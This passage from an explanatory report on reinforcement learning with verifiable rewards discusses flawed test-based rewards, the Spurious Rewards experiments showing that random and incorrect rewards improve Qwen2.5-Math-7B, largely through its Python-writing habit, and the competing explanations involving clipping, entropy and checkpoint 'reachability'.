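Zhang classified all 2,821 of these false positives and found that 47.6% were actually wrong programs. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected, and programs that failed on inputs the task didn't allow. The share of wrong programs started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests. With two other small models, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%, though Zhang checked the second figure less thoroughly.

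Wrong programs earned rewards, but training didn't increase their share of the rewarded responses, which was at its long-run level from the first steps. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. When a wrong program and a correct one pass in the same group, they get the same advantage, so training does not favour the wrong one. When every passing response in a group is wrong, training reinforces only wrong programs. According to the extra tests, this happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

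The experiment is a weak test of harm because neither copy learned much. They improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by less than 2 on a second set. The 1.5-point margin is more than half of the MBPP gain, so a gap just inside it would have been a serious loss. The measured interval is narrower than this margin, but its upper end is still roughly a quarter to a third of the MBPP gain. The models were also small and the tasks short. Zhang ran the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

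Zhang could predict which tasks would produce false positives. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share closely tracked the false positives that each task produced in training (rank correlation 0.80). About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 test suites, so repairing those suites should remove about half of the false positives. Zhang did not repair any suites to check this, and on some of the worst tasks the extra tests were at fault.

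For over-strict tests, there is some evidence of harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model, with GRPO on sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks. They ran each set with three seeds and measured the share of attempts that solved tasks in two benchmarks from other repositories:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
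| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks plus tests against wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original ones. The runs' scores overlap on each benchmark, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It is still large compared with the gain from the original tasks, which added 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and none on SWE-bench Pro.

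Replacing the never-solved tasks didn't give the same benefit, even though most of them were flawed. Those tasks almost never gave a signal, so they mostly wasted computing time. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups that did give a signal, and replacing only never-solved tasks leaves them in. A developer who looks only at pass rates will therefore remove the flawed tasks that do the least damage. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from removing misleading rewards, because the audited set also had hard tasks the model could learn from.

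In the last row of the table, the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes, but the scores hardly changed. Catching more wrong programs may also have mattered little for contest problems. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the old and new CodeContests tests, and the new tests gave clearly better results. But the new tests improved most notably at accepting correct programs, so the gain may have come mainly from fewer false negatives.

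The SWE-Gym result doesn't prove that rewarding wrong fixes is harmless, because the two benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes. A model that had learned to write fewer of them might not score any higher.

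## What happened when models were trained on random and incorrect rewards?

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba trained further on mathematics. Models from other families gained little under the same training, or got worse. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from its existing habit of writing a Python program for the problem and predicting what the program would print, so the random rewards probably didn't teach it any new mathematics.

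### Five rewards for the same training

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how little supervision RLVR needs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR questions, sampling 16 responses per question. Each run took about a day on eight GPUs. They compared five rewards and tested each trained model on MATH-500, where the starting model scored 49.4%.

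| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Accuracy after training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer matches the reference answer | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the starting model | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches that most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 70.8% | +21.4 |
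| Format | it contains at least one box with something in it | 63.2% | +13.8 |

The team collected the majority votes once, before training, and some of them were wrong. For the incorrect-label reward, the team kept only the questions where the vote was wrong, which it needed the true answers to identify. This run therefore used a different and probably harder set of questions than the other four runs.

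Qwen's default prompt already tells the model to put its final answer in a box, so the format reward encourages the model to follow that instruction. The random reward is set by a separate coin toss for each response. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that the incorrect-label reward still depends on the checker and the format reward depends on the text of the response, but the random reward depends on neither.

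### How large the gains were

All five rewards improved the model substantially, mostly within the first 50 steps, though the random reward took longer. The paper's first abstract describes the spurious rewards as "nearly matching" the correct ones. That description is fair for the majority-vote reward, which gave 93% of the gain from ground-truth rewards, but the random reward gave only 74% and the format reward 47%. The model trained on random rewards finished 7.7 points below the one trained on correct rewards, a difference of about 38 of the 500 problems.

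Which spurious reward does better depends on when training stops. After 150 steps the model reached 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the random reward, but by step 300 the random reward was ahead. The gains also changed between drafts. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (2025), a newsletter post by the co-author Nathan Lambert, lists gains of 24.6 points for ground truth, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. Those figures come from a draft the team released in May, before it archived the paper's first version in June. A difference of a few points between two spurious rewards is therefore weak evidence that one works better than the other.

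The team also varied how often the random reward was 1. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero changed nothing because every advantage was then zero. With a probability of 0.001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 responses contains any reward. The model sampled answers to 64 questions at a time, so on average it learned from about one of them.

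Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, though other researchers dispute this. They also explain why the gains can't come from most of the rewarded responses happening to be correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most rewarded responses are correct, most penalized ones are too. Because the rewards are random, a response's advantage is zero on average, whatever it contains.

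The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Qwen2.5-Math improved when the training prompts were mathematical. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Training with random rewards therefore still involves some human guidance, because someone chose the mathematics questions.

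Shao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the incorrect-label results. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so training reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. The reward also acts partly as a format reward, because a response can't match any label unless the checker can extract an answer from it. According to slides for a talk on *Spurious Rewards*, a few of the "incorrect" labels were variants of correct answers, so the reward was sometimes correct. Some of the supposedly wrong answers that Zhu and Kang collected were also correct.

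### Other models and a newer exam

The team repeated the training on eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved clearly on MATH-500 and the AMC with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, barely changed with spurious rewards and improved much only with ground truth. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with the more informative rewards, ground truth and majority vote. Spurious rewards changed the Llama models little or made them worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a later study that found gains outside the Qwen family, so the families may differ less sharply than these runs suggest.

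This result was a problem for open research on RLVR, which usually used Qwen models. Shao and colleagues list several papers that based their conclusions mainly or only on Qwen models. They retested two of the papers' methods, training on a single example and training on majority-vote answers to the test questions. Both worked consistently on Qwen models and often failed on the others.

They also tested the models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). On the 2024 exam, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from ground truth, 10.3 from the format reward, and 10.2 each from incorrect and random rewards. On the 2025 exam, which came out after every model in the study, ground truth had a clear advantage, and the other four rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, and the paper warns that differences below about 2 points may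 not be meaningful.

The paper's explanation is that the 2025 questions are less like the model's pretraining data, so rewards that only draw out existing knowledge help less on them. If the model had memorized some of the older questions, the results would look much the same.

### Python that the model cannot run

Shao and colleagues then looked for a behaviour that could explain why Qwen2.5-Math differs from the other models. They found that it often answers mathematics questions by writing Python, although it cannot run the code. When a MATH-500 question asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program that applies the distance formula. It then predicted the program's output token by token, giving 10.816653826391969, which is correct to every digit, and followed it with the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

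The team calls this code reasoning and measures it by the share of responses that contain the word "python". For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share was 65.0% before training, and those responses were much more accurate than those in ordinary prose. Other models either didn't use Python or were less accurate when they did.

| Model | Responses with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy in prose | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when forced to start with Python |
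|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

The paper's first version gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on prose responses as 28.0% in the text, 35.0% in a table and 29% in an appendix. Only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. The prose figures for Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT are rough because they are based on 39 and 10 responses, respectively.

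Whether the model writes Python depends on how a question is worded. When Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in a question about converting 999 to base six, the model still wrote Python. When they rephrased it as a question about counting 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model answered in prose. They infer that the model saw many similar questions with Python solutions during pretraining.

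Python use rose along with accuracy during training. Under most rewards, Python use reached around 90% within 15 steps. Under the random reward, it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%. Under the ground-truth reward, it rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose.

To see how much of the gain came from this change of method, the team sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used Python before training and after 150 steps. Problems where the model switched from prose to Python accounted for 58.3% of the gain, averaged over the five rewards. The paper's counts of problems show that this share varied widely between rewards.

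| Reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Responses with Python | Share of the gain from problems that switched to Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72% | 50% |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 86% | 59% |
| Format | 71.4% | 93% | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% | 82% |

After training on random rewards, the model switched from prose to Python on 142 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. On the 268 problems where it used Python both before and after training, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.8%. So the model used Python more often but did not get better at it, as one would expect if the reward taught it nothing about mathematics.

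These counts can't prove that Python caused the gains, because the model determined which problems switched to Python and something else may have improved at the same time. For example, Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating text, but their Python responses usually don't.

### Forcing and forbidding Python

The team therefore tried to change the models' use of Python directly, most simply by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's by 24.2 without any training, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6.

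These results fit the explanation, but the forced sentence seems to do more than make models use Python. Qwen2.5-7B already used Python in 92.2% of its responses and got 39.9% of those right, so using it every time should have lowered its accuracy by only a point or two, but its accuracy fell to 22.2%. The sentence may have led it to write worse programs or to skip steps it would otherwise have included.

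Another method gave a reward of 1 to any response containing the word "python", whether or not its answer was right, and 0 to the rest. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in over 99% of its responses. Its accuracy rose at least as much as it had with the forced sentence. Gains were limited outside the Qwen2.5-Math models.

The team also tried the opposite. It combined each of three rewards with a ban on Python, so that a response earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed by reward:

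- The format reward no longer improved the model at all.
- The incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, and gave smaller gains on the AMC and AIME.
- The ground-truth reward still improved the model.

Python therefore seems to explain the gain from the format reward, but it can't fully explain the gain from incorrect labels. The paper doesn't report the same test for random rewards, where the evidence for Python's role is the rise in its use and the counts of switched problems. Adding the ban to a random reward would also make the reward informative, since it would train the model to avoid Python.

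Banning Python helped models that use it badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the format or incorrect-label reward alone, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when the reward also banned Python, so the ban was the useful part of the reward.

An uninformative reward could also change habits other than using Python. The team designed a reward that gave 0 to any response containing a string repeated more than ten times, and 1 to everything else. Training with it improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and the AMC, but did little for other models or made them worse.

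### A low starting score

The size of these gains depends on the starting score of 49.4%, which the model got with Qwen's default prompt. Before any training, the team tried four other prompts on the same model. Three of them, which came from other research or labelled the question as a math problem, gave scores between 55.8% and 63.2%. The fourth, a paragraph of meaningless "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, gave 68.8%.

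*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that adding the placeholder text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points. This was a bigger gain than the instruction to use Python gave, and it brought the score within 2 points of the one reached after 300 steps of random-reward training. The paper adds that other randomly chosen passages do not always help.

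The starting score may have been low partly because the checker couldn't find an answer in about a fifth of the responses to the default prompt. That can't be the only reason, because the prompt with the highest share of readable answers (93.1%) gave lower accuracy than meaningless placeholder text, which had a share of 84.1%. The placeholder text raised the model's score by 19 points, so the model had been performing well below its ability. Much of the apparent learning in these experiments may be recovery from a bad prompt. Models trained with the default prompt and with two of the others ended at similar accuracy, so the prompts with higher starting scores showed smaller gains from training.

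### How the interpretation changed

In the abstract of the paper's first version, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues wrote that RLVR must "somehow" be bringing out useful reasoning from pretraining, and left the exact mechanism to future work, though in the body they already proposed clipping as a possible cause. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation. They now say that it can amplify behaviour the model already favours, even when the reward carries no information, and give Python as an example. They also say that random rewards can produce large gains without any genuine improvement in capability.

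The experiments in the first version support a weaker claim. Without clipping, random rewards gave no improvement on average, but some runs still reached high accuracy by chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* concludes that clipping may affect training stability without being necessary for every gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes that clipping is the cause, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

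The advice has changed less. Both versions recommend testing new methods on several model families. The plain-language summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also recommends training with spurious rewards as a control.

### What the correct rewards did differently

Correct rewards still mattered. Ground truth gave the largest gain on MATH-500 and a clear advantage on AIME 2025, and it was the only reward that helped the OLMo2 models much. It also changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B differently. After 150 steps with ground truth, the model used Python less than at the start. The largest share of its new correct answers came from the 103 problems that it answered in prose both before and after training, where accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3%.

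The ground-truth gain was 7.7 points larger than the random-reward gain, but it is risky to treat that difference as everything the checker contributed. Doing so assumes that the ground-truth run did whatever the random-reward run did, plus something extra, but it made much less use of the switch to Python. The 7.7 points show how much better the final score was with a correct checker, but they don't show how much of the ground-truth run's gain depended on it.

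Shao and colleagues think their results support the view that RLVR brings out abilities a model already has and does not teach new ones, at least with the computing power used in open research. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, hardly improved with any reward, even ground truth. The team suspects that the earlier training had captured the available gains. Lambert argues in Interconnects that much larger runs at the leading companies can teach new behaviour, and cites OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that searches the web in ways he had not seen. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for a day can't show whether those larger runs can teach new behaviour.

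## How can a reward that carries no information change a model?

Rewards decided by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right, but training on them still changes the model. The changes cancel on average, but in any single run they add up to a random drift. It is harder to explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually drifted towards higher accuracy. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much one update can gain from changing a response's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this and argues that random rewards do less damage to models that are already mostly right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* attributes the gains to how ready a model is to learn and to the information about the task in the prompt. Clipping now looks unnecessary for the gains, but neither alternative fully explains them.

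### Random pushes cancel on average

If four responses to the question about the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20 end in 210, 210, 200 and 190, and a coin toss decides each reward, there are 16 equally likely patterns of rewards. Two of them, all ones and all zeros, give every response an advantage of zero. The other 14 form seven pairs of opposites, such as 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1. The first response gets an advantage of +1.73 from 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1.73 from 0, 1, 1, 1. Advantages cancel in the same way within every pair, so each response, right or wrong, has an average advantage of zero over the 16 patterns.

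Each response's average advantage is zero whatever the probability of a reward, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and a random reward favours no response over another. When Shao and colleagues set that probability to 0.001, a group of 16 that contained any reward nearly always contained just one. The rewarded response then got an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen got −0.26 each. Any given response had a 1 in 16 chance of the first and a 15 in 16 chance of the second, so its average advantage was zero.

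The fact that most of the rewarded answers were correct therefore doesn't explain the effect of random rewards. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct and eight of the 16 are rewarded at random. On average, six of the eight rewarded responses are correct, but so are six of the eight unrewarded ones. Training then pushes six correct responses up and six down with equal strength. A correct checker would instead give all 12 correct responses a normalized reward of +0.58 and the four wrong ones −1.73.

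Random rewards can change a model even though the advantages average zero. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that when a fair coin assigns the rewards in groups of 16, the advantages have an average absolute value of 0.967. If a correct checker accepted half the group, every advantage would have an absolute value of exactly 1. Random rewards therefore push the model about as hard as correct ones do, but in directions unrelated to correctness.

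*Probe with Participation Trophies* puts this in a theorem about the gradient $\hat g$, the change to the model's parameters that one group of responses asks for. With a fair coin, and ignoring clipping,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{G}\, F(\theta; x)$$

where $G$ is the group size. The matrix $F$ measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's own responses to question $x$ depend on each of its parameters $\theta$. The reward has no influence on $F$, but the model and the question do. They determine which parameters the random pushes move, and how far.

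Random rewards can change a model's average accuracy even if the parameter updates they cause average to zero, because accuracy does not respond evenly to changes in the parameters. Suppose a small change in one direction raises accuracy by 10 points and the opposite change lowers it by 2. Choosing between the two at random with equal probability then raises accuracy by 4 points on average. If the loss were larger than the gain, accuracy would fall on average, so the mathematics alone doesn't predict that random rewards will help.

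### What clipping does to a coin toss

Clipping acts on the probability ratio $\rho$ of each token, which is its probability under the model now being updated divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. A ratio of 1.1 means that the update has made the token 10% more likely. For a token in a response with advantage $A$, the clipped objective is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

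The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Training adjusts the model to increase the average of this quantity over all tokens and responses.

Now let a coin toss decide whether the advantage is +1 or −1:

| Ratio | Objective if A = +1 | Objective if A = −1 | Average with clipping | Average without clipping |
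|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 0 |

The two cases cancel at any ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, including 1.1. Outside that range the average objective is negative, and it falls further as the ratio moves away. Because training adjusts the model to raise the objective, clipping on average discourages large changes in either direction. Unequal reward odds change the size of this effect, but the average is still negative. With one reward in a group of 16, it is −0.07 at a ratio of 1.5.

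The table treats the ratio as independent of the coin toss, but in training the ratio tends to rise for rewarded tokens and fall for penalized ones. Clipping restrains change in this case too, because the objective stops changing, and so stops pushing the ratio further, once the ratio passes 1.2 for a rewarded token or drops below 0.8 for a penalized one.

For clipping to have an effect, training must also make several updates on the same batch of responses. Every ratio starts at 1, because the model being updated is the one that wrote the responses, so the clipped and unclipped objectives give the same result on the first update. They can differ only on later updates, once the ratios have moved away from 1.

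### Does clipping amplify existing habits?

Shao and colleagues accept that the average advantage is zero, but they derive in an appendix that clipping still makes the average gradient nonzero. This agrees with the table, where the average changes once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. They cite an earlier finding that, under correct rewards, clipping makes a model explore less and rely more on what it already does, and they propose that the same happens under random rewards. In support, they report that clipping raised the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its training answers.

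*Exploration vs Exploitation* explains that the upper limit is proportional to a token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.6 can gain 0.12 before it reaches the limit, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to write, such as Python programs.

The objective can give a nonzero gradient without amplifying the model's habits. The lower limit is proportional too, so the likely token can also fall from 0.6 to 0.48, and a coin-toss reward pushes it down as often as up. The limits let likely tokens move further than unlikely ones in both directions, but they don't favour upward moves. Where clipping does add an average pull, it pulls the model back towards its behaviour just before the update. That could help to preserve a habit, but resisting change can't cause a rise like the one in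 Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which came to use Python far more often.

The calculation covers one token at a time, but a network uses the same parameters for every token, so the calculation can't rule out amplification by a less direct route. Experiments are needed to test for it.

### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping from random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways. They switched it off in the code, or they limited training to one update per batch of responses, either by processing the whole batch at once or by collecting smaller batches. The run with clipping became more accurate and used more Python, but none of the three runs without it did the same over 650 steps. When the team repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, the results varied widely.

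Their runs at other nonzero reward probabilities all led to large gains, which is some evidence that clipped training is more reliable. In each run, accuracy fluctuated at first, then climbed and stayed high. The early fluctuation looks like random drift. The later stability is harder to explain, because random updates should also be able to lower accuracy again.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports the opposite result from nearly the same experiment. The team trained the same model on the same DeepScaleR questions with fair-coin rewards and groups of 16, running the experiment several times both with a clip of 0.2 and without clipping. The unclipped runs often improved, and the clipped ones could get worse. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

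The team calculates from these figures that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concludes that clipping can't provide a useful signal. But the calculation compares average sizes regardless of sign, and under random rewards the unclipped part points in a different direction each time. A correction one-seventeenth as large could still matter after hundreds of steps if it always pointed the same way. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence than this calculation.

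The two ablations contradict each other, and neither has many runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used the prompt from its training library, whereas Shao and colleagues used Qwen's own. The model's starting score is very sensitive to the prompt. Differences like these, or chance, may have affected the results more than clipping did.

A model can gain from random rewards without clipping, although clipping may still make gains more reliable in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports an early set of 55 runs with OLMo2-7B in which clipping was switched on but had no effect, because no token's ratio ever left the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Fifteen of these runs used random rewards and groups of four responses. Five of the 15 gained more than 10 points, and one went from 16.0% to 85.5%. None of another 15 runs with groups of eight gained more than 10 points, although a larger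 exploratory sweep had found almost no difference between the two group sizes.

### Entropy and the advantage of being mostly right

Even if clipping doesn't teach the model anything, it might still change how the model behaves. *Exploration vs Exploitation* studies clipping's effect on entropy, which measures how spread out a model's choices are. A model with higher entropy gives more varied responses to the same question.

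A standard approximation predicts that random rewards leave entropy unchanged, because they are as likely to favour a common response as a rare one. In the team's runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The approximation misses these changes because it leaves out clipping and the smaller second-order effects of each update.

Without clipping, whether random updates raise or lower a model's entropy depends on how one-sided its choices already are. In the team's analysis of a model with two options, random updates lower entropy on average if the model picks the first option with a probability between 0.176 and 0.824, and raise it if the preference is stronger. Language models are nearly certain of many of their tokens, which fits the rise in entropy the team observed. Clipping adds a term that lowers entropy.

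This partly supports Shao and colleagues, because it means clipping does make a model concentrate on fewer responses. But concentration doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In the unclipped runs, accuracy improved while entropy rose. When the team replaced the DeepScaleR questions with harder ones from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data but improved little. Concentrating on a few responses helps only if they are usually right, and on hard questions they often aren't.

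To explain who benefits, the team calculates how much of a correct checker's signal random rewards destroy. Let $n_c$ be the number of correct responses in a group of $G$. A correct checker gives the correct responses rewards that are above the group average, and the sum of these excesses is the signal. Under a fair coin, the expected loss of signal is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

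For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight responses are correct, 3 when 12 are correct, and 1.75 when 14 are. The loss also varies less from group to group as $n_c$ rises above half the group size. The team concludes that stronger models lose less and are therefore more likely to improve, and that their accuracy curves fluctuate less.

The formula is symmetric, however, so a group with two correct responses also loses only 1.75. The team explains that the two groups differ in the kind of error. With 14 correct responses, a coin flip rewards one wrong response on average and fails to reward seven correct ones. With two correct responses, it rewards seven wrong ones on average and fails to reward one correct one. Stronger models produce fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reach fewer of them.

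The model of lost signal can explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why their accuracy would rise. The expected loss equals the whole signal that a correct checker would have sent, whatever the value of $n_c$. A strong model loses less only because a correct checker would have sent it less signal, and on average it still receives none.

The team's experiments fit the claim about strength. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though the plain Llama models got worse in Shao and colleagues' runs. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. But the distilled Llama had also learned a new style of reasoning, so strength is not its only difference from the plain models. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with random rewards, only more slowly.

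Without clipping, the distilled Llama rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Around step 150 its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy collapsed. The team therefore sees clipping as a way to keep training stable.

### Two models, the same responses

If current accuracy determines which models gain from random rewards, it should do so through the responses they write, because less accurate models write more wrong answers that can be rewarded. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tested this by giving two models identical responses.

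The team used two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo2-7B. The first came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The second had seen another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses a selected mixture of data, including arithmetic word problems. The task was to solve new word problems that the team generated from templates, so memorized test questions can't easily explain the results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* examines such memorization as a cause of gains on familiar benchmarks.

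Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 questions, and the team set the reward for each response by tossing a coin. It then trained both checkpoints, without clipping, on both sets of responses with the same rewards. It did this 16 times.

| Responses written by | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
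| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows, the same number of wrong responses got a reward, so that number can't explain the difference. Something about the model itself must affect how it responds to the same material. The later checkpoint also improved while getting most of its answers wrong, which is hard to fit with the idea that strong models benefit. The team notes that its experiment doesn't refute the theorem in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which concerns models that train on their own responses.

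The statistical evidence is mixed. Only one of the six tests the team planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple tests. It showed that when both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's responses, the later checkpoint changed more, whether up or down, by an average of 13.6 points compared with 1.8 for the earlier one. No planned test established that the later checkpoint gained more. When both trained on the later checkpoint's responses, it did better than the earlier one in 11 of 16 repetitions. A 95% interval for its average lead was entirely above zero, from 3.3 to 19.0 points, but the planned test counted only how often it led.

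The scoring adds a further doubt, because these models often answer a question and then invent another, and the main scoring method can pick up a number from the invented one. The team also scored only the text before the next invented question. By that measure, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, which reverses their order. Training with random rewards lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on who wrote the responses, and raised the later one's to 38.4% or 39.3%. The later checkpoint still gained more, but the earlier one was clearly not weak or unresponsive, since it started higher and its score fell with training.

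### Three stages of response to training

The team calls what it wants to measure reachability: how far, and how readily, a model can improve from its present state within given limits on training. Formally, it is the highest average performance that any allowed training procedure can reach within a budget $B$:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

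Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $\mathcal{A}$ is a training procedure, and $J$ is the score after training. Random-reward training is one allowed procedure, so its average result gives a lower bound. The team likes random-reward training as a measuring tool because the reward can't teach the model the answers, so any improvement must come from the model, the prompts and the training process.

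A model's current score isn't enough to predict how much it will improve when trained on rewards. OLMo2-7B got 3.5% of the arithmetic problems right both after 462 billion tokens of pretraining and after 839 billion. When trained on correct rewards, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best from the later one reached 55.0%.

The team trained 37 OLMo2-7B checkpoints with correct and with random rewards and described three stages. In the dormant stage, neither reward helps. In the receptive stage, correct rewards help a lot and random ones help little. In the autodidactic (self-taught) stage, random rewards can also produce large gains.

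| Stage | Example checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards | Best final accuracy, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |

The order of the stages seems to hold, but the last stage is unstable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Mid-training also included arithmetic problems like those in the test, so the "self-taught" models had recently trained on similar problems. On short programming tasks and questions about invented facts, random rewards again worked better at later checkpoints, though the timing differed by task. SmolLM2, a smaller model, reached only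 the receptive stage.

The measured effect of random rewards also depends on whether grading enforces the answer format. In 15 of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards, the model finished with at least 50% accuracy. When grading also required the answer to be on a separate line in the requested form, none of those 15 reached 50%, and most were close to zero. The models gave correct numbers more often but ignored the instruction about where to put them.

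### The best run and the average run

Many of the striking figures in this research come from the best of several runs. In 32 runs of random-reward training on ordinary arithmetic questions, the last mid-training checkpoint fell from about 20.5% to an average of 14.0%. The best run finished at 78.0%. Three runs gained more than 10 points, and 15 ended at or below 5%.

The best run shows that coin-toss rewards can produce a sequence of updates leading to high accuracy, but not that they tend to. Picking out the best run also requires knowing the right answers. The team calculates that choosing one of eight runs adds at most three bits of information about the answers, but notes that one bit is enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one. The team defines reachability using the average, although its charts often show the maximum.

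Random rewards can also undo what training has achieved. In one experiment, OLMo2 received correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. One run fell from 90.5% accuracy after 100 steps to 3.0% at the end, and another fell from 78.5% to 1.0%. Three others kept large gains. By contrast, in the runs of Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate once it had improved.

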